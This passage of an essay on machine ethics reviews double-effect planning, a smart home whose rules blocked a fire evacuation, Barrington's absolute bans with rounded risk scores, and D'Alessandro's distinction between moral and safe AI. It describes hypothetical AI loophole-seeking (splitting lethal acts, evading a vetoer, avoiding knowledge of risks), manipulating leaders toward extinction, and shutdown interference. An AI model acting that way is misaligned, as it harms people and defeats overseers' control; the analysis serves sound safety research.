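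Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend the method to whole plans. They require the final state of the world to have a positive total utility, and call this a weaker form of utilitarianism. The total includes good things that the plan did not cause. If the description of the world includes a million happy people in another country, a demolition to make room for a car park could pass even if it killed a thousand bystanders. They also prove that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that every known method can take a time that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The proportionality clause only requires adding up the utilities once. The clause about means is hard to check because a harm may serve the goal only through a combination of several steps, and a plan with 100 steps has about 10³⁰ combinations.

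### A house that would not evacuate

Exact clauses can also forbid things that everybody wants. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that used a reimplementation of HERA. They expected it to respond to a fire at night by turning on the lights and getting everyone out. They had given turning on the lights a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety a utility of +10. People needed the lights to find their way out, so a bad effect was a means to a good one. The program therefore ruled out the evacuation.

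The clause about means ignores the size of a harm, so using one unit of electricity was enough to block a rescue. Dennis and Fisher point out that many people could have read the model and approved it without noticing the problem. The developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further result of the lights being on, rather than as a means.

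That repair makes sense for a light bulb, but an AI could describe almost any harm this way. It could list "the bodies release energy" as the cause of the benefit and "the people die" as a further result, which brings back the problem of closeness. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking a system against scenarios where people already know the right answer. Their own test was whether the house would always evacuate in a fire. A similar test for a more powerful AI would be whether it never permits the shell, whatever utilities someone enters for the new lives.

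A language model learns from text and feedback, and has no written value of γ to inspect. Researchers can instead compare its answers with people's. *MoCa* (2023) does this with causal and moral judgment tasks, and its moral stories vary in, among other things, whether a harm is a means or a side effect and whether the agent benefits. Such stories can show whether a model distinguishes means from side effects. To test proportionality, an experimenter could keep a side-effect death constant while raising the number of people saved from five to five trillion, then repeat the questions with people created instead of saved. A model that behaved as if it had a fixed harm weight would change its answer at some number in both series. One that behaved as if it accepted the procreation asymmetry would never accept the death for the sake of creating people.

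### The case for an absolute ban

Since the numbers are such a problem, we might give the AI a ban that no benefit can override. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends such bans on safety grounds, without assuming that any absolute moral rule is true.

One argument for a ban on such killing is that the AI might be mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one chance in a billion that we would want an AI to kill millions of innocent people, and one chance in a thousand that it wants to because of faulty training. If we find that it wants to, faulty training is about a million times more likely than a case in which we would agree. We should therefore expect a well-written ban to improve its behaviour, even though the killing might be right in some conceivable case.

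Barrington's other main argument starts from a case much like the standard one, in which the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could make a million other beings ten times happier. An AI that maximised wellbeing would want to replace us. We could try to prevent this by teaching it that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, but if that is false, a clever AI may find evidence against it or draw strange conclusions from it. It might decide that we are valuable because we have human DNA, and replace us with unconscious creatures that have it too. An AI with an absolute ban can believe that the replacements would be better and still leave us alone.

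The ban helps in the standard case only if it covers side effects, which the Catholic ban on intended killing does not. But an absolute ban on side-effect deaths needs a rule for actions that only risk causing death, and D'Alessandro's objections begin with this problem.

D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that avoided all such acts could do almost nothing. We could ban only acts above some level of risk, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and people will sometimes have good reason to call it too high or too low. A cut-off also doesn't help the AI choose when every option is over it. If an AI has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, it is crucial that it choose the thousand deaths, but a rule that merely prohibits both gives it no reason to.

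### Barrington's rounding rule

Barrington's model answers some of these objections. Each act gets two scores, one for how badly the agent can expect to violate its duties and one for the expected value of the results. The AI compares the duty scores first and uses the value scores only to break ties. On its own, this would make the AI avoid even the smallest extra risk of killing, however much value it lost by doing so, so Barrington rounds each duty score to the nearest multiple of some number n, which depends on the context.

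Suppose that each expected death adds one to the duty score and that n is 0.1. Driving to the supermarket has perhaps one chance in ten million of killing someone, which rounds to zero, so the driver may go if the trip is worth it. The lethal shell scores eight billion, and no number of new lives can make up for that while the AI has an option that rounds to zero. If the AI must choose between a thousand deaths and extinction, it chooses the thousand deaths because they have a far lower score.

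Rounding expected deaths also works better than ignoring small probabilities. A rule that ignores small probabilities could treat a one in ten million chance of killing everyone like the same chance of killing one person. Under Barrington's rule, the first amounts to 800 expected deaths and the second rounds to zero.

The cut-off is still arbitrary, and it is hard to find one that works for both ordinary projects and extinction. The table gives the results for three values of n in a case where the AI could also do nothing and cause no deaths.

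| Value of n | Expected deaths that round to zero | Dam expected to kill five workers | Largest chance of killing everyone that benefits could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 0.05 | Forbidden | one in 160 billion |
| 100 | up to 50 | Allowed if worth it | one in 160 million |
| 1 million | up to 500,000 | Allowed if worth it | one in 16,000 |

With n at 0.1, an AI could not build a dam if it expected five workers to die, even to give clean water to millions. With n at a million, it could build the dam, but it could also take a one in 16,000 chance of killing everyone for a large enough benefit. All three values forbid the standard case, where the deaths are certain. An engineer could use a smaller n for projects that might cause extinction, but would then have to decide which projects those are.

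An AI could also split a forbidden act into small ones. If a shell has a trillion collectors, each adds an average of 0.008 expected deaths, which rounds to zero when n is 0.1. The AI could launch them one at a time without ever breaking the rule. Barrington noticed a similar problem and suggests making the rounding stricter as the agent takes more risks. The AI would then need an accurate record of its past risks and a rule for deciding which of them belong to the same project.

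Barrington's own example gives a stranger result. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only scare her, and nobody is in danger. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero. If enough lives might depend on it, he should pull the trigger. But if he checked the revolver first, he should not pull it, whatever he found.

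Barrington accepts this result, which violates a standard principle of decision theory. The result arises because Ronnie's uncertainty keeps the risk low enough to permit the shot, while the chance of saving people makes the shot worth taking. The worry is that an AI could have a reason not to find out whom it is about to kill. If it were planning a rescue, it might prefer a rough estimate of the risk to bystanders, because a more exact one could make the rescue impermissible.

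Barrington suggests two ways of training an AI to obey such a ban. One is to punish it for taking a risk even when nothing goes wrong. For example, the AI would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient's headache went away. The other is to train two modules, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks the ones with unacceptable risks. The maximiser would learn to propose only acts that the vetoer allows.

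Those might not all be safe. Barrington warns that an AI may look for loopholes in its duties, for example by making people so miserable that they kill themselves. A superintelligent maximiser would be very good at finding a plan that causes deaths the vetoer doesn't recognise. If the vetoer had learned about killing mostly from examples of weapons and poisons, it might approve a large order of solar panels even if the project would lead to deaths.

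### Why a moral AI need not be safe

D'Alessandro argues more broadly that giving an AI a respectable moral theory is not the same as making it safe. He calls an AI morally aligned if it can assess nearly any act by rules that have a good claim to be moral, and those rules largely guide what it does. An AI is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who ignore its insults is safe but not morally aligned. A consequentialist AI that sacrifices many human test subjects for a greater good may follow its moral theory perfectly, but it is not safe.

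D'Alessandro finds dangers in several standard versions of duty-based ethics, which seems the natural choice for a safe AI because it is popular, has strong rules against harm and has already been expressed in formal logic. For example, some philosophers think that an agent should commit as few violations as possible over its whole existence, even if that means committing one now. An AI that accepted this view and gave harm enormous weight might kill everyone to avoid helping to create new people.

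Others think an agent may not commit a violation now even to prevent itself from committing more later. An AI that followed this rule would not kill anyone, but it could try to persuade us to stop having children. D'Alessandro thinks it might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everybody else. He would still regard the resulting extinction as a catastrophe, just as a suicide can be a tragedy when the person was ill or under pressure. An absolute ban on killing would not prevent it, since nobody would have been killed.

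One reply is to put safety rules above the moral theory, so that the AI does what the theory recommends unless a safety rule forbids it. D'Alessandro doubts that such a system would be coherent. If the theory said that ending procreation was the only way to avoid wronging people, and a safety rule forbade promoting that, it is unclear what the AI should do. The safety rules would also face the same problems with risk as any other absolute ban. He does not claim that no moral rules could make an AI safe. He gives safety priority when the risk of catastrophic harm is great enough, but he does not claim that it must always come first. An AI that killed five people to perfect a technology that would dramatically improve human life would be unsafe by many standards, but he does not conclude that we should never build it.

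Barrington's proposal includes one safeguard that does not depend on how the AI weighs lives. The AI has an absolute duty not to interfere with a shutdown button, even if it prefers that nobody press it, and to comply if someone does. This would let people halt a shell that the AI had wrongly decided to build, as long as they worked out what the first collectors were for while the project could still be stopped.
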